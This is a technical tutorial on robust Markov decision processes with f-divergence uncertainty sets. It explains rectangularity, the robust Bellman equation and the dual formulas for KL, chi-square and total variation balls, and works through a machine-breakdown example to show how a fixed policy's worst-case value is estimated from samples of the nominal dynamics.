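# Robust f-divergence Markov decision processes: estimating a policy's worst-case value from samples of the nominal dynamics

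## What is a robust Markov decision process, and what is its worst-case value?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes are partly random. A decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model to operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical use was managing inventories over time. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by trial and error, commonly uses the same model.

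A robust Markov decision process (MDP) uses a set of candidate transition probabilities instead of assuming the exact ones are known. A policy's worst-case value is how well it does under the worst candidate in the set.

### The ordinary model, on one machine

A machine is either running or broken. While it runs, its owner earns a reward of 1 per step, and at the end of each step it breaks with probability 0.1. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be random, with probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. The owner's policy here is to keep the machine on.

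Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the next step's reward by γ, the following step's by γ², and so on. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. A discount factor of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance at every step that the business closes for reasons unrelated to the machine.

To find the value V of a running machine, add one step's reward to the discounted value of whatever comes next:

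V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0) = 1 + 0.81 V

This gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation, which holds in every state s of any MDP with a fixed policy:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P0(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P0(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. With finitely many states, this is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution.

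### What happens if 0.1 is wrong?

If the machine breaks with probability q per step, its value is 1/(0.1 + 0.9q). This is 3.57 at q = 0.2, a third less than the owner expected, and 6.90 at q = 0.05.

The 0.1 might be off for two reasons. First, the owner may have estimated it from too little data. If she watched machines of this type for 100 running steps and counted 10 failures, the standard error of her estimate is 0.03, so failure probabilities from 0.04 to 0.16 are all plausible, and the value could be anything from about 7.4 down to 4.1. More observation would narrow that range. Second, the machine may end up working somewhere other than where she collected the data, and more data from the original place would not fix that. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment plan for hospital A when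 the only available records come from hospital B. They also mention robot controllers that learn in a simulator and then perform poorly in the real world.

The nominal dynamics, P0, are the transition probabilities that the analyst can work with, which come from a simulator or from the environment that produced the data. The analyst defines an uncertainty set around P0 that contains every set of transition probabilities the policy should withstand. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected discounted return over all dynamics in the uncertainty set, and the transition probabilities that attain this minimum are the worst kernel. People often picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics in the set that minimize its return.

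For the machine, let the uncertainty set contain every failure probability from 0 to 0.2. A running machine is worth more than a broken one, so the adversary picks 0.2, and the robust value is 3.57. The owner can expect at least that much if the real failure probability lies in the set, but has no such guarantee if it lies outside.

Evaluation takes a policy as given and computes its robust value. Optimisation looks for the policy with the highest robust value, so it has an outer maximum over policies with the evaluation problem inside it. The policy with the highest robust value can differ from the one that is best under the nominal dynamics. Suppose the owner could also lease the machine out for a guaranteed 0.45 per step, with the lessee bearing all breakdowns. Leasing is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 whatever the failure probability is. At the nominal probability of 0.1 she should run the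 machine herself (5.26 against 4.5), but on robust value she should lease it (4.5 against 3.57). What follows is mainly about evaluation, which is the simpler task and the relevant one when somebody is given a finished policy and wants to know how badly it could go.

### Measuring distance from the nominal dynamics

An interval of failure probabilities is easy to write down when there are only two possible next states. With more of them, one needs some measure of how far a distribution P over next states lies from the nominal distribution P0. The f-divergences are a family of such measures. Each one starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it under the nominal dynamics:

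D(P, P0) = Σ_s′ P0(s′) f( P(s′)/P0(s′) )

The argument of f is the ratio t of a next state's probability under P to its probability under P0. If P equals P0, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. Yang and colleagues' definition also requires P to give zero probability to any next state that has zero probability under P0. The uncertainty set is the ball of all P whose divergence from P0 is at most a radius δ.

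Three choices of f are common in the literature: the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the chi-square divergence and total variation. The table gives f for each and what a radius of 0.1 means for the machine.

| Divergence | f(t) | Distance of failure probability q (above 0.1) from the nominal 0.1 | Worst q at δ = 0.1 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | q log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.9) | 0.257 | 3.02 |
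| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | (q − 0.1)²/0.09 | 0.195 | 3.63 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | q − 0.1 | 0.200 | 3.57 |

A radius is therefore meaningful only for a specified divergence. With δ = 0.1, the failure probability can rise to 0.257 under KL but only to 0.195 under chi-square.

Papers also scale the same divergence differently. The total variation in the table has a factor of one half. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, omit this factor from what they call the variation distance, and Yang and colleagues omit it from their L1 ball. Without it, a radius of 0.1 permits a failure probability of only 0.15, which makes the robust value 4.26 instead of 3.57. Some other differences between papers are harmless. For example, Ho and colleagues write the KL function as t log t − t + 1, which gives the same divergence as t log t because the ratios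 average to 1 under P0 and the extra terms cancel.

Yang and colleagues prove a general bound on how far a fixed policy's robust value can fall below its nominal value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every state-action pair has its own ball of radius δ, the difference is at most γh(δ)/(1 − γ)², where h(δ) is √(2δ) for KL, √δ for chi-square, and δ for variation distance defined without the factor of 1/2. The bound implies that the robust value approaches the nominal one as the radius shrinks to zero, but it is very loose. For the machine with a chi-square radius of 0.1, the bound on the loss is 28, while the actual loss is 1.63 and no policy with rewards of at most 1 can be worth more than 10.

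### Rectangularity

The machine example so far has one uncertain probability. A larger model has a separate distribution over next states for every state-action pair, so the modeler must specify which combinations of these distributions the adversary may choose. The usual assumption is rectangularity, which comes in two versions.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses the distribution for each state-action pair separately, from that pair's own set. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may constrain one another. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

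With f-divergences, an s-rectangular set usually gives each state a divergence budget shared by all its actions. Ho and colleagues require the sum of the actions' divergences to stay below a fixed number. Yang and colleagues set that limit at the number of actions times δ, which is another scaling difference between papers. If a policy always takes the same action in some state, the adversary can leave the other actions at their nominal probabilities and use the whole budget on that one. With ten actions and the budget of Yang and colleagues, such a policy faces a ball of radius 10δ. A policy that randomises makes the adversary spread the budget across actions. The best robust policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to be random, whereas a compact sa-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

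### The robust Bellman equation

Under sa-rectangularity, the robust value of a fixed policy satisfies an equation that differs from the ordinary one in a single place. The worst-case average of next-state values takes over from the nominal average:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ min_P Σ_s′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

The minimum is over the uncertainty set of the pair (s,a). For an s-rectangular set, the minimum moves outside the sum over actions because the adversary chooses for all actions in the state together. For the machine with a total variation radius of 0.1, the equation is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives V ≈ 3.57, as before.

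Minimising state by state like this fails without rectangularity. Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts, and the unknown quality of a lubricant moves failures from one shift to the other. The machine fails with probability 0.1 + x by day and 0.1 − x by night, with x somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst lubricant has x = 0.1 if the machine starts by day and x = −0.1 if it starts at night, and the value is 4.89 in both cases. The robust Bellman equation, however, minimises in each state separately, so it puts the failure probability at 0.2 on both shifts and gives 3.57, a value that no lubricant produces.

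With a rectangular set this cannot happen. Let V be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, and in every state pick a distribution that attains the minimum (one exists as long as the set is compact). Because the set is rectangular, these distributions together form a member of it, P*. V solves the ordinary Bellman equation for P*, so V is the policy's value under P*. For any other member P, one ordinary Bellman update of V under P cannot give a result below V, because V is computed with the smallest possible average in every state. Bellman updates preserve order, so further updates under P cannot fall below V either, and they converge to the policy's value under P. The policy's value under P is therefore at least its value under P* in every state.

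Grand-Clément notes that, under rectangularity, the adversary solves an MDP of its own. This MDP has the same states, its actions are choices of transition probabilities, and its rewards are the policy's losses. Evaluating a fixed policy is therefore the same kind of problem as solving an ordinary MDP, and it does not require the uncertainty set to be convex.

Without rectangularity there may be no efficient method. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that evaluating one fixed policy over a general convex set is NP-hard. In the construction, the decision maker has no choices, and the only reward comes from visiting one particular node of a graph. The adversary minimizes this reward by keeping the process away from that node for as long as possible, ideally with a tour that passes through every other node before returning. Such a tour is a Hamiltonian cycle, and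 deciding whether a graph contains one is NP-complete. Grand-Clément also proves that, for a compact convex set, the robust Bellman equation for the best policy gives the right answer under all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular. The recursion can therefore work without rectangularity for special problems, but not in general.

The robust Bellman operator takes any guess V and returns the right-hand side of the equation. If two guesses V and W differ by at most c in every state, their averages under any distribution P also differ by at most c, because the weights in P are non-negative and sum to 1. The minima over P then differ by at most c too, and the discount factor shrinks that bound to γc. An operator with this property, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, which here is the solution of the equation. Repeated updates converge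 to it from any starting guess, and the error falls by at least a factor of γ each time. Starting from 0, the estimates for the machine are 1, 1.72, 2.24 and so on, approaching 3.57. The general bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 56 updates, though here 18 are enough.

The definition above fixes the dynamics for all time steps, but an adversary could instead change them at each step. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, call these the static and game formulations, respectively, and study how they connect. Both give the same worst-case value for a policy that depends only on the current state when the uncertainty set is compact and rectangular. This is because the adversary's problem is itself an MDP, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that does not change over time.

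### Where the model comes from

According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973, using sets that would now be called sa-rectangular. The model in its present form dates from two 2005 papers. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attached a set of probability measures to each state-action pair and proved that, under rectangularity, all the main results of ordinary dynamic programming have robust counterparts. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, showed that the optimal value is the same whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first, even when the sets are not convex. They used this result to derive a robust dynamic programming algorithm.

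Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) named s-rectangular sets and solved the resulting subproblems with general-purpose optimisation software, which worked mainly for small problems. Ho and colleagues then developed much faster methods for s-rectangular sets with f-divergence budgets. With S states and A actions, their robust update for a KL budget takes time of order S²A log A, while off-the-shelf interior-point algorithms need at least order S^4.5 A.

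### Two ways to find a worst case

All of these algorithms need explicit transition probabilities, which are often unavailable. A physics simulator, for example, may have millions of possible next states, or a continuum of them, and it produces samples of the next state rather than a list of probabilities to minimise over. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the term generative model for a simulator that one can query for a next state from any state-action pair.

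One way to find a worst case is to train an adversary, a second agent that learns to lower the policy's return by choosing disturbances. If that agent learns badly, the worst case it finds will be too mild. The alternative is to solve the inner minimisation by convex duality. For an f-divergence ball, this turns the search over distributions into a search over one or two numbers. The nominal dynamics then enter only through an average, which we can estimate from samples.

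## How does duality replace the search over dynamics with a search over one or two numbers?

Each update of the robust Bellman equation requires a minimisation for every state-action pair. Given the values V(s′) of the possible next states, the minimisation finds the lowest average of V under any distribution P within divergence δ of P0. We call this average the worst mean.

The direct approach treats the probability of each next state as an unknown, which gives S²A unknowns for a model with S states and A actions (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*). With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is a billion unknowns. The dual problem has two unknowns per state-action pair, or 200,000 in this example, and for the three common divergences algebra removes one of the two.

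### From probabilities to weights

Start by writing P as a reweighting of P0. Let L(s′) = P(s′)/P0(s′) be the weight on next state s′, and let E0 stand for an average under P0. Then:

- the average of V under P is E0[L V];
- the divergence of P from P0 is E0[f(L)];
- the probabilities in P sum to one exactly when E0[L] = 1.

The problem becomes:

minimise E0[L V] over L ≥ 0, subject to E0[f(L)] ≤ δ and E0[L] = 1

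Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this change of measure because it gives a convex problem in L with every average taken under the nominal distribution. It also works for a continuum of next states, where L is a ratio of densities. Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, formulates worst-case averages the same way on general probability spaces. No choice of L can give positive probability to a next state outside the nominal distribution's support, since the definition of an f-divergence ball rules that out.

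### Pricing the constraints

Next, replace the two constraints with prices. Let λ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of divergence, and let η, which may have either sign, be a price on total probability. Consider the expression

E0[L V] + λ (E0[f(L)] − δ) + η (1 − E0[L])

If L satisfies both constraints, the second term is zero or negative and the third is zero, so the expression is at most E0[L V]. Minimising it over all L ≥ 0, including weights that violate the constraints, can only lower it. So for any λ and η, the minimum is a lower bound on the worst mean.

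Collecting terms gives

η − λδ + E0[ L (V − η) + λ f(L) ]

In this expression, we can choose the weight on each next state independently, so minimising over the function L splits into separate problems with one unknown each. At a next state with value V, we choose the weight t ≥ 0 that minimises t(V − η) + λf(t).

The convex conjugate of f gives the answer. Its definition is f*(u) = sup over t ≥ 0 of [ut − f(t)]. Taking a factor of −λ out of the one-unknown problem shows that its minimum is −λ f*((η − V)/λ). The best lower bound is then

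sup over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λδ − λ E0[ f*((η − V)/λ) ] }

This is the dual problem, and the next subsection shows that its value equals the worst mean. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) gives this derivation for general f-divergences, with applications to investment and inventory. Some of its signs are reversed because it bounds a cost from above. The formula divides by zero at λ = 0, so the paper uses a convention there: the last term is 0 if η is no higher than the lowest possible V, and otherwise the whole expression is negative infinity. The dual expression at λ = 0 is therefore at most the lowest value in the support, which is the correct worst case for an adversary with no penalty on divergence.

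Two features of the dual make it useful with samples. First, P0 appears only inside an average of a known function of V. If we fix λ and η and draw one next state s′ from a simulator, then η − λδ − λf*((η − V(s′))/λ) is an unbiased estimate of the dual objective. We don't need to know which next state we drew, only its value. Shapiro proves more generally that if membership of the uncertainty set depends only on the distribution of the weights L under P0, then the worst mean depends only on the distribution of V under P0. An f-divergence ball meets this condition because it constrains L only through E0[f(L)].

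Second, any local maximum in the search over λ and η is a global maximum. This is because the function being maximized is the minimum over L of the Lagrangian, which is linear in λ and η for each fixed L, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

For an s-rectangular set with one divergence budget per state, the same steps give each state one λ, shared by its actions, and each action its own η.

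### Why the best lower bound equals the worst mean

So far we know only that the dual cannot exceed the worst mean. To show that the two are equal, we treat the worst mean at radius d as a curve, w(d).

The curve never rises, because a larger ball gives the adversary more choice. It is also convex. If we mix a distribution that attains w(d₁) equally with one that attains w(d₂), the mixture's mean is the average of w(d₁) and w(d₂). Because f is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most the average of d₁ and d₂, so w at that midpoint is at most the mixture's mean.

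At any δ above zero, a convex curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Let −λ be the slope of that line, so that w(d) ≥ w(δ) − λ(d − δ) for every d. Any distribution P with divergence d has a mean of at least w(d), so

(mean of V under P) + λ(d − δ) ≥ w(δ)

The left-hand side is the penalized expression for a P whose probabilities sum to one. With this λ, its minimum is at least w(δ), so by the upper bound we already have, it equals w(δ). The same argument, applied to total probability instead of divergence, gives η.

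The argument needs δ > 0, so that the curve continues on both sides of the point. Ben-Tal and colleagues express the same condition by noting that P0 has divergence 0 and so lies strictly inside the ball. This is Slater's condition, the standard requirement for a convex problem and its dual to have the same value.

Hu and Hong prove that the dual still equals the worst-case mean with infinitely many next states, for KL balls around discrete or continuous distributions, if bad outcomes have a light tail. This means that E0[exp(−V/λ)] is finite for some λ. Without a light tail, the worst-case mean is minus infinity however small the radius. They show that this also happens with total variation, because every total variation ball contains a small KL ball. In a discounted MDP with bounded rewards, V is bounded, so the light-tail condition always holds.

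### The KL formula

For KL, f(t) = t log t and f*(u) = exp(u − 1). If we set the derivative of the dual with respect to η to zero, we get η = λ − λ log E0[exp(−V/λ)]. Substituting this back leaves a search over λ alone:

worst mean = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E0[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }

The minimising weights give the worst distribution:

P(s′) = P0(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / E0[exp(−V/λ)]

The adversary tilts the nominal distribution towards low values, and λ sets how steeply. If one next state is worth λ less than another, its weight is e (about 2.7) times as large. Hu and Hong point out that the tilted distribution has the same support as P0. Many other robust methods produce worst-case distributions concentrated on a few points.

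When V is normal under P0, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2λ) − λδ. This is largest at λ = σ/√(2δ), which gives a worst-case mean of μ − σ√(2δ). The tilted, worst-case distribution of V is also normal, with the same standard deviation and this lower mean.

The best λ is 0 when the ball is large enough to contain a distribution that puts all its probability on the lowest-valued next states. Hu and Hong showed that this happens once δ reaches log(1/κ), where κ is the total nominal probability of those states. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same fact to a whole MDP. Once δ is at least log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability, the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The robust value is then the return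 along the worst possible path, regardless of the probabilities in P0.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, put the KL formula into the robust Bellman equation and also allow the distribution of rewards to vary, so each state-action pair has two one-variable searches, one for the reward and one for the next state. They also note that removing η puts the average inside a logarithm, so the formula is no longer linear in P0 and the plug-in estimate is generally biased.

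### The chi-square formula

For chi-square, f(t) = (t − 1)², and f*(u) = u + u²/4 as long as u is at least −2. Suppose for now that this holds at every next state. The dual expression becomes

E0[V] − λδ − E0[(V − η)²]/(4λ)

The best η is the nominal mean E0[V], which turns the last average into the nominal variance Var0(V). The best λ is then half the square root of Var0(V)/δ, and the result needs no search at all:

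worst mean = E0[V] − √(δ Var0(V))

The weight on a next state falls in a straight line as its value rises: L = 1 + √δ (E0[V] − V)/√Var0(V). For a next state far enough above the mean, this would be negative, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. The adversary can only cut the weight to zero, and the short formula then gives a number that is too low, because it credits the adversary with negative probabilities. When u is below −2, the conjugate is −1, and the formula that covers every case is

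worst mean = sup over c of { c − √( (1 + δ) E0[ max(c − V, 0)² ] ) }

Here the weights are proportional to max(c − V, 0), so next states with values above the cut-off c get no weight. If the best c is at or above the highest possible value, the max has no effect and the two formulas agree.

### The total variation formula

For total variation with the factor of one half, f*(u) equals u between −1/2 and 1/2, stays at −1/2 below that range and is infinite above it. Because of the infinite part, η can be at most λ/2 above V_min, the lowest value of any next state in the support. For a given λ, that highest η is also the best one. Writing c for η + λ/2, which then equals V_min + λ, gives

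worst mean = sup over c of { E0[min(V, c)] − δ (c − V_min) }

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) give an equivalent formula in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, with δ/2 in place of δ because they define total variation without the factor of 1/2.

The worst distribution moves probability δ from the highest-valued next states to the lowest-valued one. The best c is the value at which that removal stops. V_min is the only quantity in these formulas that is not an average under P0. Finding it from samples requires drawing the worst next state at least once, which may take a long time if that state is rare.

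### A worked example

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal mean is 9 and the nominal variance is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9.

The chi-square worst mean is 9 − √(0.1 × 9) = 8.05. The weight on the bad outcome is 1.95, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.195, and the weight on the good outcome is 0.89. Both weights are positive, so the short formula applies. The formula is wrong only when δ is above 9. At δ = 16 it gives −3, although no outcome is worth less than 0.

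For total variation, the best cut-off is c = 10, and the worst-case mean is 9 − 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 8.0, because the adversary moves probability 0.1 from the good outcome to the bad one.

For KL we can find the answer from both sides. On the primal side, look for the largest bad-outcome probability q that the ball allows. At q = 0.2568 the divergence is

0.2568 × log(2.568) + 0.7432 × log(0.7432/0.9) ≈ 0.0999

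This distribution is just inside the ball, and its mean is 7.432. The worst mean is therefore no higher than 7.432. On the dual side, try λ = 8.81:

−8.81 × log(0.9 × exp(−10/8.81) + 0.1) − 8.81 × 0.1 = 8.312 − 0.881 = 7.431

The worst mean is therefore no lower than 7.431. Together, the two calculations bound it to within 0.001, and these bounds hold even if the q and λ used are not the best ones.

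| Divergence (δ = 0.1) | Probability of the bad outcome | Worst mean | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.100 | 9.00 | – |
| KL | 0.257 | 7.43 | 8.8 |
| Chi-square | 0.195 | 8.05 | 4.7 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 8.00 | 10 |

The bad-outcome probabilities match the worst failure probabilities of the machine, which also had a nominal probability of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1.

A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have a KL worst mean of 9 − 3 × √0.2 = 7.66, somewhat higher than 7.43. The KL worst mean therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, and a rare large loss lowers it. The short chi-square formula uses only the mean and variance.

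### A poor λ still gives a valid bound

Every λ gives a lower bound on the worst mean, so a search that stops early, or a λ left over from an earlier calculation, can only make the answer too pessimistic. These are the values of the KL formula in the example for several choices of λ:

| λ | 2 | 5 | 8.8 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 4.29 | 7.03 | 7.43 | 7.41 | 7.14 | 3.91 |

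The dual objective is flat near its maximum, so λ does not have to be exact. Setting λ to 10 lowers the bound by less than 0.02, and being off by a factor of nearly two in either direction lowers it by 0.3 to 0.4. A very poor choice of λ still gives a valid lower bound, but not a useful one. With total variation, for example, λ = 5 gives a bound of 4.0, when the worst mean is 8.0.

Searching over distributions, as a trained adversary does, errs in the opposite direction, because every distribution in the ball has a mean at or above the worst mean. If the adversary in the example raised the bad-outcome probability only to 0.2, the reported worst mean would be 8.0, which is 0.57 too high. That number alone doesn't show how much lower the mean could go. A dual bound gives a lower limit on the mean, so the reported value is too high by at most the gap between the two.

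The guarantee applies to the distribution used to compute the averages. If we compute them from samples, any λ gives a lower bound on the worst mean around the empirical distribution. The worst mean around P0 may be higher or lower.

### λ as the cost of a larger radius

The line in the proof of equality had slope −λ, so the best λ is the rate at which the worst mean falls as the radius δ grows. In the KL example λ = 8.8, so raising δ from 0.10 to 0.11 should lower the worst mean by about 0.088. Recomputing it at δ = 0.11 gives 7.345, a fall of 0.086. The fall is slightly smaller than predicted because the curve flattens as δ grows.

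The other two formulas are simple enough to check by differentiating. In the example, the chi-square worst mean is 9 − 3√δ, which has a slope of −4.7 at δ = 0.1. The total variation worst mean is 9 − 10δ, which has a slope of −10. The three slopes aren't directly comparable, since a unit of radius means something different for each divergence.

Under KL, the worst mean falls fastest when the radius is near zero. It falls from 9 to 8.55 at δ = 0.01, where λ is about 24, then to 7.43 at δ = 0.1 and 5.05 at δ = 0.5, where λ is down to 4.6. Since nobody knows exactly what radius is right, λ is worth reporting next to the worst mean. The calculation already produces it, and it shows how much the worst mean would change if the radius were a little larger or smaller.

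### The penalised form

Instead of limiting the adversary to a ball, we can let it choose any distribution and charge it a fixed price λ for divergence:

minimise over P: (mean of V under P) + λ D(P, P0)

The derivation is the same as before, except that λ is now a given number and the term −λδ disappears. The dual has only η left to search over:

sup over η of { η − λ E0[ f*((η − V)/λ) ] }

For KL, the penalised value is −λ log E0[exp(−V/λ)], which requires no search. A small λ penalises divergence only lightly, which makes the adversary strong. As λ grows, the penalised value approaches the nominal mean.

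Yang, Wang and colleagues use this form because they want to tune the dual variables with stochastic gradient steps that each use one sampled next state. The gradients of the constrained dual are unbounded if λ can approach zero. For chi-square, for example, the gradient with respect to λ contains (η − V)²/(4λ²). Fixing λ keeps the gradients bounded. In their version of the MDP, the penalty on the adversary adds γλ times the divergence to the return at each step. The resulting Bellman operator is still a contraction with factor γ, so repeated updates converge as before.

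At a single state-action pair, the distribution that solves the penalised problem also solves a constrained one. Let P_λ be the distribution that the penalised adversary picks, and let δ_λ be its divergence from P0. Any other distribution with divergence of at most δ_λ has the same penalty or a smaller one, so if it had a lower mean, the adversary would have picked it instead. P_λ is therefore the worst distribution in the ball of radius δ_λ, and the penalised value exceeds the constrained value by the penalty λδ_λ. In the KL example with λ = 8.81, the penalised value is 8.31 and the penalty is 0.88, so the worst mean is 7.43.

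The matching radius depends on V, however, so one λ for all pairs corresponds to a different radius at each. Keep the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 and λ at 8.81, and change only what the outcomes are worth:

| Good and bad outcome | Penalised adversary's bad-outcome probability | Matching radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 0.122 | 0.0026 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.257 | 0.10 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.518 | 0.55 |

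The penalised adversary barely distorts the first pair, where it has little to gain, and heavily distorts the third. A constrained adversary with δ = 0.1 everywhere would raise the bad-outcome probability to 0.257 in all three cases. The right choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the radius represents measurement error in the transition probabilities, the constrained form fits better, because that error does not grow when more is at stake. The penalised form suits an analyst who wants to know how large a distortion it takes to do serious damage.

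Yang, Wang and colleagues also prove a matching result for whole MDPs. For any radius there is a λ at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value from a given starting distribution, and for any λ there is such a radius. This match is weaker than the one at a single pair, because the penalised value includes the penalty for divergence. With a KL radius of 0.1, the running machine had a robust value of 3.02 and a worst-case failure probability of 0.257. Its penalised value is also 3.02 when λ is about 1.44, but the adversary then raises the failure probability to 0.475. The machine's value at that failure probability is only 1.90, and the divergence penalties add the other 1.12.

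A penalised value can still give a lower bound for the constrained problem. If the adversary stays within radius δ at every state-action pair, the penalty is at most γλδ per step, so a policy's robust value is at least its penalised value minus γλδ/(1 − γ). This bound can be very loose when λ is the same everywhere. For the machine, the best single λ is about 1.2 and gives a bound of 1.74, while the exact robust value is 3.02. Most of the gap comes from the broken state, where the formula subtracts the full γλδ at every step although the adversary has no other next state to choose. With a separate λ for each state, 2.66 while the machine runs and 0 once it has broken, the bound equals the exact robust value.

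## How is the worst-case value of a fixed policy computed from nominal samples?

The plug-in method draws a batch of next states from the simulator, treats the batch as the whole nominal distribution, and solves the resulting robust Bellman equation with the dual formulas. Wang and colleagues use this method with KL balls to search for a good policy. To evaluate a fixed policy instead, one replaces the maximum over actions with an average weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

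### The plug-in procedure

1. For each state s and each action a that the policy may take there, draw N next states from the simulator and store them.
2. Set V(s) = 0 in every state. Any other starting guess also works.
3. For each pair (s,a), look up the current values of its N stored next states and solve the dual on them. With a KL ball, this is the one-variable search over λ, with the average over the N samples in place of E0. The maximum is the pair's worst mean.
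4. Set the new V(s) to Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ × (worst mean of the pair) ].
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no state's value changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
6. At the final values, give each stored next state its worst-case weight, which for KL is proportional to exp(−V(s′_n)/λ), and scale each pair's weights to sum to one. The total weight of the samples that landed in a given next state is its probability under the estimated worst kernel.

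Every sweep must use the same samples. They then define a single robust Bellman operator, which is a contraction, and the plug-in estimate is its fixed point. With fresh samples in every sweep, the values would keep fluctuating.

Each update adds sampling error, and these errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues show that if a sample-based update is off by at most e, whatever value function it is applied to, the final value is off by at most e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per update could therefore grow to 1. With few samples, the estimate also tends to be too high.

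### The machine, by hand

Suppose the owner draws 100 next states for the running machine and 10 of them are breakdowns, so the estimated break probability is 0.1. Let the KL radius be 0.1. A broken machine stays broken in every sample, so its value remains 0.

In the first update both next states are worth 0, so no choice of dynamics matters and V = 1. In the second, a running machine is worth 1 and a broken one 0. The best λ is 0.881, and the dual gives

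−0.881 × log(0.9 × exp(−1/0.881) + 0.1) − 0.881 × 0.1 = 0.743

The new value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.743 = 1.67. The break probability behind this worst mean is 0.257, and it stays the same in all later updates. This is because, with only two next states, the adversary always chooses the highest break probability that the ball allows, whatever the value of a running machine. Each update therefore computes 1 + 0.9 × 0.743 × V.

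| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.12 | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Best λ | – | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.86 | 2.13 | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Nominal value | 1.00 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 4.62 | 5.19 | 5.26 |

The best λ is proportional to the scale of the value function, so the λ from the previous sweep is a good starting point for the next search.

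### When to stop, and how to read off the worst kernel

The contraction property bounds the stopping error. If the latest update changed no state's value by more than c, the next can change it by at most γc, the one after that by γ²c, and so on. The remaining changes add up to at most γc/(1 − γ). For the machine, the 13th update is the first to change the value by less than 0.01. The change is 0.008, so the estimate is within 0.072 of the limit. The actual error is 0.016, because each change is 0.67 times the previous one, rather than the 0.9 times assumed in the bound.

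Computing the worst-case kernel requires a tighter tolerance than computing the value. Grand-Clément proves that if the values are within ε of the fixed point, the policy's value under the kernel obtained from them is within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the robust value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.18.

In the machine's sample, the weight of each of the 10 breakdowns rises from 0.01 to 0.0257, and the weight of each of the 90 other outcomes falls from 0.01 to 0.0083. Resampling the stored next states with these weights simulates the worst kernel, and some deep reinforcement learning methods do this. The owner can also check the calculation by solving the ordinary Bellman equation for the weighted dynamics. These dynamics lie in the ball around the empirical distribution, so the policy's value under them cannot be below the plug-in robust value. When rewards are non-negative, sweeps that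 start from 0 approach the robust value from below, so it lies between their result and the value under the weighted dynamics.

Sweeping can be slow when γ is close to 1. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the general bound requires 688 sweeps to guarantee an error below 0.1. Grand-Clément describes an alternative, policy iteration for the adversary. It solves the ordinary Bellman equation under some kernel in the set, has the adversary pick the worst distribution at each state given the resulting values, and repeats with the new kernel. Its guaranteed rate is no faster than that of the sweeps, but in the machine example it needs only one round. Solving under the nominal kernel gives 5.26, the adversary responds with a break probability of 0.257, and solving again gives 3.02. A third method solves a convex program that maximises the sum of V(s) over all states, subject to each V(s) being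 no larger than the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation.

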